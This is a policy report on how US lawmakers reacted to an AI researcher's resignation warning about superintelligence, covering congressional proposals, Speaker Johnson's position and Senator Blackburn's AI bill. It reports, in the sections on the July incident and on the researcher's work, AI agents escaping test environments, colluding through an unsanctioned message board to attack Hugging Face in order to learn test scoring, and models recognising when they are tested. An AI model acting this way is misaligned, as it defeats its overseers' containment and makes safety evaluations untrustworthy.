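# The US political response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

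## Coxon's warning and US AI law in early September 2026

AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on September 8, 2026. In a thread on the social network X announcing his resignation, he accused Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The thread received about 100 million views overnight. Over the following weeks, dozens of members of Congress called for action, some of them promoted bills to test or halt the most advanced systems, and President Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a few companies built.

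### The thread and its author

Coxon, then 27, was not a safety researcher but worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. The first of his seven posts said that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Self-improving AI systems would design and train their own successors with little human help, which could make progress much faster and much harder to control. In another post, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he predicted superhuman systems that "can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

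In the third post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. This is a claim about what other people believe and offers no evidence that they are right, but colleagues could confirm or deny it, and some did within hours.

According to Coxon, frightened people carry on because of competition. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but never fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone to start the last stage of the race, which he said "should not be launched from a private company's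 Slack."

Coxon said that no company could build such a system responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In his sixth post, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026), he added that the fix might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do. That is too harsh, since a ban is a definite proposal, but legislators would still have to decide what counts as an improvement, who measures it and when the ban ends.

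The audience for Coxon's warning grew for days. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said it had reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for the news site Axios, reported 115 million views on the evening of September 9. The blogger paddo counted 169 million on September 13, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI over safety in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so none of these figures measures how many people saw the posts or were persuaded by them.

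Accounts of Coxon's career seem to contradict each other, mostly because they compress it. He wrote of three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic together, which Fortune's headline turned into three years at "the lab". According to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, he worked first at OpenAI and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He told Mills that he had spent four months there and left two months before his equity would have vested, which takes six. These figures imply more than two and a half years at OpenAI, then a short stay at Anthropic from about May. However, a Daily Caller report cited by paddo has him joining in July, and some critics say that he stayed only six weeks. Neither fits the four months that Coxon himself gave.

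Coxon's short stay limits what his warning can show about Anthropic in particular. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared what would come: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. He reported from his daily work that models now recognize when someone is testing them and reason about it, which makes the tests harder to trust.

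### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He replied on X that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He rated the risk from current models as low. Press accounts tended to omit that last point and blur the dates. Coxon's "end of the decade" means roughly 2030 and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, but *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the researchers as warning of destruction "this decade". The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal judgment, not a measurement, and another expert with the same information could arrive at a very different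 number.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team before Coxon resigned, and news outlets reported his departure on September 12. In his September 11 essay, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had left two weeks earlier, in late August. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his decision sooner. He was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Hubinger had been his manager, and Benton vouched that Hubinger meant the 10%.

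Benton's essay is also closer to a legislative program than Coxon's thread is. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were gaining capabilities and how close the models were to self-improvement, and to face stricter rules on reporting accidents and near-misses. He also wanted minimum standards for their safety plans, with outsiders checking that the plans met them. He thought that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, but saw antitrust law and a lack of political will as obstacles. Companies that agreed to slow down could face liability for colluding, and he doubted that the political will would appear while the public could not see what was happening inside the companies.

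The companies' leaders did not contradict any of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and international coordination between governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the two differed widely on the remedy. In an essay a day earlier, Amodei had argued for pacing AI development, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo read Amodei's agreement with Coxon as a way of keeping control of the decision.

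This carried more weight in Washington than years of warnings from outside because it came from insiders. A lawmaker could dismiss an academic or an activist by saying that the critic had never seen the systems in question, but could not say that of Hubinger and Marks, who work with models before the public sees them. VandeHei and Allen made this argument to their readers, "especially members of Congress", and wrote that it seemed reckless not to take such people seriously. Hubinger and Marks were also speaking against their employer's apparent interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said the warning could complicate the sale. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, made the insiders central to his own case the next day, writing that "the very people building this technology"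 admit the danger.

Skeptics argued that AI companies play up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and some of them soon questioned Coxon's motives too. He answered that he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI. A better reason for caution is that an employee with inside access can report a fear honestly and still be mistaken about the risk. VandeHei and Allen themselves called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Lawmakers could safely conclude from the replies that senior safety staff at a leading company did not think the central safety problem was solved, and were willing to say so under their own names.

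### The attack on Hugging Face

Lawmakers cited a July 2026 incident at OpenAI about as often as they cited Coxon. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves to reach a goal, when the agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. About a week apart that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computers, and both paused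 some evaluations while they added monitoring. Benton, a former Anthropic employee, wrote that Anthropic's milder record was partly due to luck.

The argument about slowing AI development began before Coxon's warning. In February Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take the lead. At the end of July more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026), dates a surge of public attention from Coxon's post but adds that the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown increased it further. Any assessment of how the resignation affected September's politics has to account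 for these other events.

### Federal law as it stood

No federal law specifically regulated AI models. General laws on fraud, computer crime and consumer protection applied to AI companies, but no federal statute required developers to test a frontier model before release, obtain a license for it or tell the government that it existed.

Presidents had instead used executive orders, which direct federal agencies. Such an order can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it unilaterally. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

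In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI, but it did not subject developers to mandatory federal review before a release. As of September 13, paddo noted, the August review framework was voluntary and still unpublished.

That same June, in an action separate from the order, the administration also showed that it could restrict AI models without any new law. The Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's latest models, and the company responded by withdrawing both from everyone, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported. Lawmakers wrote export controls for goods that cross a border, and some experts, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, doubt that they suit software that a company runs on its own servers for customers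 elsewhere. Export controls also set no general safety standard, so the government could stop a particular model without having told developers in advance what a safe one would look like.

### What a new law would need

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and doing so commits nobody else to supporting it. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills die there. If it survives, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass it in identical words before the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A statement on X, a draft and an introduced bill are therefore very different from one another, and all are far from being law. Congress can also create a select committee, a temporary body for a subject that cuts across the standing committees, but it usually investigates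 and makes recommendations and cannot send bills to the floor.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 members. The 2024 election gave Republicans 53 seats, so a bill with every Republican behind it would still need seven more votes, and a Democratic bill would need at least 13 Republicans. Certain budget bills can pass by simple majority, but Senate rules confine them to taxing and spending.

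Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, makes those votes harder to find. Without waiting for Congress, California enacted a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. Most companies would prefer a single national rule to dozens of local ones, but many state officials and a good number of senators in both parties fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. A bill's sponsors can therefore lose as many supporters over preemption as they gain with its safety rules.

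Congress also had little time to pass a law. All 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate were up for election on November 3, 2026, and members spend much of the preceding weeks campaigning at home. Congress returns after the vote for a lame-duck session, in which defeated and retiring members still hold their seats. The term ends on January 3, 2027, less than 17 weeks after Coxon's thread, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Sponsors short of time often try to attach their text to a bill that Congress passes every year, especially the defense authorization bill.

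## The first responses in Congress, September 9 to 16

Members of Congress began to respond on September 9, the day after Coxon's thread. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote on X that Congress "needs to convene a special session on AI", and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a select committee on AI. By September 11 dozens of members had called for urgent action, according to Solender's Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. The following week the House left Washington until after the election without voting on AI safety.

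### Calls for urgency and for caution

Members agreed that Congress should act urgently but had not agreed on a remedy. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Solender. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, publicized his existing bill to require a kill switch, a control that lets a person shut an AI system down. Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. Solender judged that Congress as a whole had reached the "concepts of a plan" stage.

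Luna's proposal also didn't specify a policy. A special session would have given members time, but she described its subject only as AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like". People who wanted a ban and people who wanted faster growth could both have supported it. Still, she was one of the few Republicans who asked their party's leadership to change its plans that week.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sounded more reluctant than Olszewski. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". He still wanted Congress to legislate, though with care, and is the co-sponsor of Lieu's kill-switch bill.

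### The proposal for a select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego made the most developed new proposal of the first three days, a Senate select committee. He proposed it in a letter to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader. In *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office tied the letter directly to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply. The committee would have members and leaders from both parties, power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to produce legislative recommendations.

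Extinction took up little of the committee's proposed agenda. Gallego wanted hearings on national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, critical infrastructure and AI's demand for energy. He also praised the technology, citing an estimate that it could raise world output by as much as 7% over ten years. He argued that Congress did not need to settle the experts' disputes over "timelines or probabilities" before it responded. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hubinger's 10% figure is arbitrary, because a far lower one would still justify an inquiry. It helps less with choosing a law, because a member deciding between a reporting rule and a ban on new models needs some view of how likely the disaster is.

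A select committee is easier to create than a law because either chamber can set one up by resolution, without the other chamber's agreement or the president's signature. With subpoena power, it could compel executives to testify and companies to hand over internal test results, which would address Benton's complaint about secrecy. But the committee could not order a company to test a model or delay a release, and any law it recommended would still have to go through the usual legislative process.

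The Senate had tried something similar in May 2024, when a bipartisan working group led by Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap was meant to guide the committees and proposed no specific legislation. More than two years later, Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. Schumer's group was informal and had no subpoena power, so Gallego's committee would have been much better at gathering information, but it would have had the same difficulty turning its findings into law.

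Gallego also asked for the committee to start with the next Congress, in January 2027. Even if Thune and Schumer had agreed at once, it would not have heard any evidence for almost four months. The proposal therefore suited members who thought the subject was serious but were not ready to support any particular rule.

Lieu was also privately pitching his party's leaders on a bipartisan House committee on AI, to be set up if Democrats won the House in November. Some members disliked the idea because the new committee might clash with existing ones over which subjects each handles. Control of a subject brings hearings, publicity and influence over bills, and members spend years earning seniority on a committee to get them. AI involves commerce, science, defense and the courts, so the new committee would intrude on several others. Most of Solender's sources still said the idea had wide support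 and a decent chance.

House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, who would probably become speaker if Democrats won, had not decided on a select committee. He already had his own group for the subject, the party's Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. According to Representative Zoe Lofgren's office, its members included Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the energy and commerce committee. A select committee would have overlapped with the jurisdictions of both committees. That may have made Jeffries hesitate, although none of the three gave it as a reason.

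### A senior Democrat's dissent

Not every Democrat was alarmed. One ranking member, the most senior minority-party member on a committee, told Solender anonymously that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

Discounting the most dramatic claims is a reasonable rule of thumb for a politician, because lobbyists and activists constantly tell members of Congress that disaster is near, and a member without technical training cannot check each claim. The rule works poorly on Coxon's report of what AI developers privately fear, since Hubinger and Marks had confirmed it, but it is a fair response to the forecast.

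The ranking member supported a select committee, saying it "would be a waste" for committee staff to learn about AI in depth when a new panel could do that work for them. Other members objected to a new panel because it might take work away from them. Though skeptical, the ranking member conceded that Capitol Hill needed a better grasp of AI and wanted Congress to act, but only in ways that didn't depend on Coxon being right.

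### The second week

On September 11, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter that asked Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the House back "immediately" and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. Lieu, George Whitesides of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts also signed it. According to Solender, who obtained a copy, the signers imagined future children reading a history called "Why Congress Slept", probably written by AI. They did not specify which law Congress should pass. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, they wrote that reasonable people might disagree about how to regulate AI but not about "the imperative for Congress to act".

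On September 13, Jeffries told ABC that Congress should "take decisive action now so that we can slow down", and said that House Democrats would meet on Tuesday to discuss AI. He cited the companies' chief executives, who by then had also called for a slower pace. He was now firmer on the need to act, but had still not named the bill he would pass.

Members of both parties also started smaller projects together. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus, a voluntary group of members with no formal powers. It aimed to start work on a federal framework for AI and to give small AI businesses a voice in it, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a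 vote on their existing bill to evaluate AI systems.

Solender thought the mood might matter, since cross-party cooperation now tends to come after crises. He pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. But the first of those laws came ten months after the attack and the other two well into 2022, so they are not much of a guide to a single week.

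Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was more guarded on September 15 than Moran, who had put his name to a bill. "There is no doubt that we must win the AI race," she told the television channel Newsmax. She also wanted Americans to be safe, and expected a conversation about whether safeguards should be "an industry-led thing" or come from Congress. Yaffee (2026), in *Katie Britt*, described her remarks as a search for middle ground. They were compatible with almost any outcome, including no law.

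*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Liccardo's letter had 107 signatures by September 16, all from House Democrats. That was about half of the party's House members and a quarter of the House. The same day Trahan, Lieu, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, all members of the House AI Caucus, held a press conference at which each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. Beyer said that many members "in both parties" wanted their leaders to deal with the issue before the recess.

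Some of this pressure predated Coxon's thread. On August 10, according to MeriTalk, 19 members led by Casar and Delia Ramirez of Illinois asked Johnson to schedule immediate hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, after the two companies' models escaped their test environments. Five weeks later, more than five times as many members signed Liccardo's letter. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the requests differed and the chief executives had since endorsed a slowdown.

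The reasons members gave also varied. Gallego's office began with Coxon, while Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites". Yaffee, writing for an Alabama audience, traced the calls for regulation to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Jeffries described that attack as the House was leaving Washington. Coxon's thread probably explains why so many members spoke in the same week, but many of them found the attack a better argument for a law because it had already happened and did not rely on a forecast.

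### Why the House had only four days

The House calendar was already short before Coxon resigned. Gringlas (2026), in *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms*, reported that the House voted on September 1 to fund the government through December 11. The vote removed the deadline most likely to keep members in Washington. On September 2 Republican leaders were still denying that they would leave early. Wu (2026), in *House Republicans may stick around*, reported that they wanted the time for unfinished work such as the annual defense policy bill, not for AI.

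Johnson reversed course the next day and canceled House votes for the last two weeks of September, which left four days of business, starting on September 14, before the November 3 election. The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026) appeared five days before Coxon's thread, so the House cannot have left early to avoid his warning. The motives were more likely electoral. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans split over leaving Washington early for campaign trail* described vulnerable Republicans who wanted more time in their districts and party hard-liners who threatened to disrupt floor business.

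AI safety was one of many subjects the House put off. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) listed the defense bill, the farm bill and the renewal of lapsed surveillance programs among the items that would wait until after the election. For the one week that remained, Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and energy costs.

The House was due to leave on September 17 and return on November 9, a recess of seven and a half weeks. Solender called it six weeks, Liccardo seven, and Beyer two months. The Senate planned to stay about two weeks longer, so senators had some time to debate AI, but nothing they passed could have become law before the House returned.

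Four days would not have been enough to write a sound law on frontier AI from scratch, and Liccardo's group asked for more. Trahan said that the proposals were ready and that "we just need the willpower to move them forward". But the majority party controls the House floor. The minority's main way around that control is a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign. Liccardo's letter had fewer than half that many signatures and did not commit its signers to any bill.

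Because Democrats could not schedule a vote, many of them talked about acting in 2027. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said that AI "should be one of our top priorities in the next Congress", and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. This position was realistic, but it also suited a party that hoped to win the House in seven weeks, because it turned a demand for immediate action into a reason to vote Democratic. Johnson confirmed on September 16 that the recess would go ahead. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported two days later that the House had gone home.

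### Johnson's argument and Landsman's

On September 13, Johnson explained on two television programs why he would not reverse himself again. On CNN he said that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He said it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down. He told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution".

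In Johnson's view, the obstacle was that nobody had a solution. He said the companies "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be" and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had argued the night before that the major companies should pace development themselves.

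Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had already told Solender the opposite. Landsman said that reducing the federal debt would take decades and a great deal of courage, but that regulating AI was "so straightforward". "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," he said, adding that Johnson did not care. That weekend, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slowing the development of their models, which seemed to support him.

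The China argument is strongest against a moratorium. If American companies stopped by law and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink. But most of the proposals members had made by then were not moratoriums. A company can build a shutdown control or submit to an outside evaluation and keep developing its models, perhaps somewhat more slowly. Johnson did not say how much such rules would reduce the lead. On September 15 he told reporters, "I think you need independent auditors," and also favored transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

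There is also a tension in Johnson's rejecting a six-month halt ordered by Congress but accepting one chosen by the companies, since either would give China the same six months. The best defense of his position is that companies can resume work as soon as they see a rival gaining, while a law stays in force until Congress changes it. But if any company can resume at will, the rivalry that Coxon described remains. A rule that binds all of them would remove the fear of being overtaken, at least by other US companies.

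The two governments would have to reach some agreement to remove the fear of China. Johnson said that he expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to discuss AI at their meeting later that month, and that they needed to "make commitments to one another". But he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI and did not say who else would check that each side kept its commitments.

Johnson's point about the lack of consensus was stronger. Four companies can all favor a slower pace and still disagree about who should test a model, what result should block its release, and whether a federal law should override state laws. Democrats also disagreed with each other. In June Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had circulated a draft AI bill. The leaders of Jeffries's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Lieu, rejected it in the *House AI Commission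 Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The gap had narrowed by September, when Lieu signed a letter recommending Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act for consideration, but the earlier dispute showed that the problem was not straightforward. Landsman's "everyone" was also too broad, because a rule that the largest developers could easily afford might be a burden for the small companies in Fry and Subramanyam's caucus.

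Even so, disagreement is a poor reason for Congress to wait for the companies. Committees exist to choose between competing proposals, and Congress routinely passes laws on subjects its members do not understand, such as drug safety and aviation, by delegating technical decisions to an expert agency. Landsman underestimated the difficulty of the task, but he was right that industry opposition, the usual obstacle, was weaker than normal. Johnson had good reason to refuse to rush a bill through in four days, but that did not justify leaving, since the members who wanted a law were asking for more time to write one.

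Johnson preferred auditors but did not go on to support a law. On September 29, before a meeting with AI executives in Washington, he said of new safeguards, "I hope it's voluntary," according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). He thought the companies could "see the handwriting on the wall" and would act to reassure investors and the public. An independent audit is more demanding than the self-audits that Beyer and his colleagues had dismissed, because someone outside the company judges the results. But if the audit is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can refuse to be audited.

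## Senator Blackburn's op-ed and her AI bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted more than the voluntary safeguards Johnson hoped for, and she wrote an op-ed urging Congress to act. The op-ed's outlet, date and wording are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether she named Coxon or which harms she put first. Her earlier columns and her draft law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, are better evidence of what she wanted. She published the first outline of the bill almost nine months before Coxon resigned, so he cannot have given her the idea.

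Blackburn wrote two columns in support of the bill in 2026, and both began with AI's present effects rather than the risk of extinction. *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* (Blackburn, 2026) opened with its uses in Tennessee, where health care companies use it for diagnostics and a Nissan plant uses it to spot defects. She also discussed the cost of data centers. Her April column, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, concentrated on children. She accused social media companies of designing their products to be addictive and wrote that AI had "only made the problem worse", with chatbots that sexualize children in role-play and encourage users to kill themselves. The week before, she had joined a rally outside the Capitol with parents who had lost children to such harms. Because these harms were already happening, a senator could campaign on them without taking any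 view of superintelligence.

### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

Blackburn's influence on AI law came from a fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using the budget procedure, which is limited to taxing and spending, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, changed the clause to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted federal broadband money. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version. The moratorium then needed only a simple majority.

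Opposition grew within the Republican Party. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, attacked the moratorium in The Washington Post. A group of Republican senators, including Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, reportedly wrote to Thune about it. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, said it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

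In 2024 Tennessee had enacted the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorized AI imitation, and Nashville's music industry did not want to lose it. Blackburn first tried to save such laws by negotiating with Cruz. On June 29 they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued in court that almost any costly rule did so, which made the exemptions much weaker than they seemed.

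Child-safety campaigners objected, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. According to TIME (2025), she said it could "allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted it 99 to 1, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

TIME thought the moratorium became untenable once Blackburn withdrew her support. That is plausible, because the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed only four Republicans to strike it, and Hawley and Paul had already signed the letter with her. The final count is a poor measure of how many senators objected to preemption. By then the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and they had nothing to gain from a recorded vote to stop states from protecting children. Cruz, for example, had not changed his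 mind. In September 2026 he was negotiating another bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

At the time of the vote, California and New York were working on laws for frontier AI developers, and the moratorium would have pressured both states not to enforce them. Both laws were later enacted, becoming the first American rules on catastrophic AI risk. Blackburn had defended state laws to protect children and musicians, but she also helped remove an obstacle to these rules.

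### What her bill would require

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. Eight days later, Senator Blackburn's office announced a section-by-section summary of a bill to write that order into law, in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The bill's title is an acronym for a long phrase about eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Her office released the full 291-page text on March 18, 2026, with *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It said the bill would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

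The draft bill's central obligation is a duty of care. Mollenkamp's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reports that the bill would place this duty on AI developers. The law already imposes such a duty on drivers and doctors, who must take reasonable steps to avoid harm they could foresee. A duty of care can cover dangers legislators have not thought of, which is useful because AI changes every few months. But a developer may not know exactly what the duty requires until a regulator writes detailed rules or a court decides a case.

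According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the bill would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over harm from a defective design, a missing warning or an unreasonably dangerous product. If a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, for example, the parents could sue without waiting for a federal agency to act. They could argue that the company should have designed the product differently or warned them about it.

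Lawsuits are much less useful against the disasters Coxon described. They compensate victims after the harm, and they deter a company only up to what it can lose. A developer that causes damage worth many times its assets will pay for only a small part of it, and nobody can sue after human extinction. A law against catastrophes therefore has to work before the harm occurs.

Blackburn's bill does have provisions of that kind. It would require large frontier developers to adopt protocols for managing catastrophic risk and to report to the Department of Homeland Security. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements her office published in April, one supporter pointed to testing by the Energy Department and the collection of data on incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The choice of the Energy Department makes some sense, since it runs the national laboratories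 that design nuclear weapons and has some of the world's largest supercomputers. A separate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would give the department a similar role.

The same supporter praised a provision to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent. The center is part of the Commerce Department and tests models with their developers' cooperation. It exists by executive decision, so an administration that disliked its findings could close it without asking Congress. Permanent status would remove that threat, but the center would still need money, staff, and someone with the authority to act when a test went badly.

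For children, the draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had promoted for years and which would require online platforms to protect minors from specified harms. The draft also adds requirements for companies that offer chatbots and AI companions. For artists, it includes the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A singer could then take action against an unauthorized AI recording in any state, including states without a law like Tennessee's.

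The draft would also phase out Section 230, the part of a 1996 communications law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. This extends the bill well beyond AI. Social media companies, online forums and review sites rely on Section 230, and many would fight its repeal even if they had no objection to testing frontier models.

Combining so many proposals gave Blackburn a broad set of allies. The Authors Guild and Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, both welcomed her draft. Another endorsement in the same release singled out model evaluation and the effect on the workforce. Her office chose these statements, so they show the range of her support but not its size. The combination also gave opponents of any one part a reason to oppose the whole. The Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 as a separate bill, but it died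 in the House. Combining it with the repeal of Section 230 and a new testing program was unlikely to make it easier to pass.

### Her change of position on state laws

In July 2025 Blackburn defended states' right to regulate AI, and less than six months later she proposed to override some of their laws. The proposal she summarized in December would replace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, including the common law that people use to sue over injuries. The state laws most exposed were therefore the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which her 2025 vote had helped to protect.

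In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, the column she wrote after the 99–1 vote, Blackburn noted that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, she wrote, "these states have every right to take action to protect their residents." She objected to removing state protections without replacing them, which she later called "AI amnesty". Mollenkamp reported that Blackburn was still making this argument against Cruz in March 2026.

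This answer is consistent, and on child safety it is also convincing. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Blackburn wanted federal child-safety rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the White House framework treated them as a maximum. Under her version, families in states with stricter rules would keep those protections.

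Blackburn's bill would replace the states' own rules on catastrophic risk, so protection would depend on the federal rules. On paper, hers are stronger than California's, because California's law does not have the government test developers' models. But AI companies want relief from state laws far more than they want federal tests, and a compromise could keep the preemption and weaken the tests. Blackburn had abandoned one deal for roughly that reason and would have to be ready to do it again.

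Her 2025 column contains a better argument against her own bill. She wrote that states can respond quickly to a new problem, and that Congress can later choose the best of their approaches as a national standard. California's frontier AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, after she published her summary. Congress would have replaced it before anyone could tell how well it worked. That is a reason to make the federal rules on catastrophic risk a floor as well, at least for a few years, although companies would then lose the single rulebook she promised them in her columns.

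### Her place beside Trump

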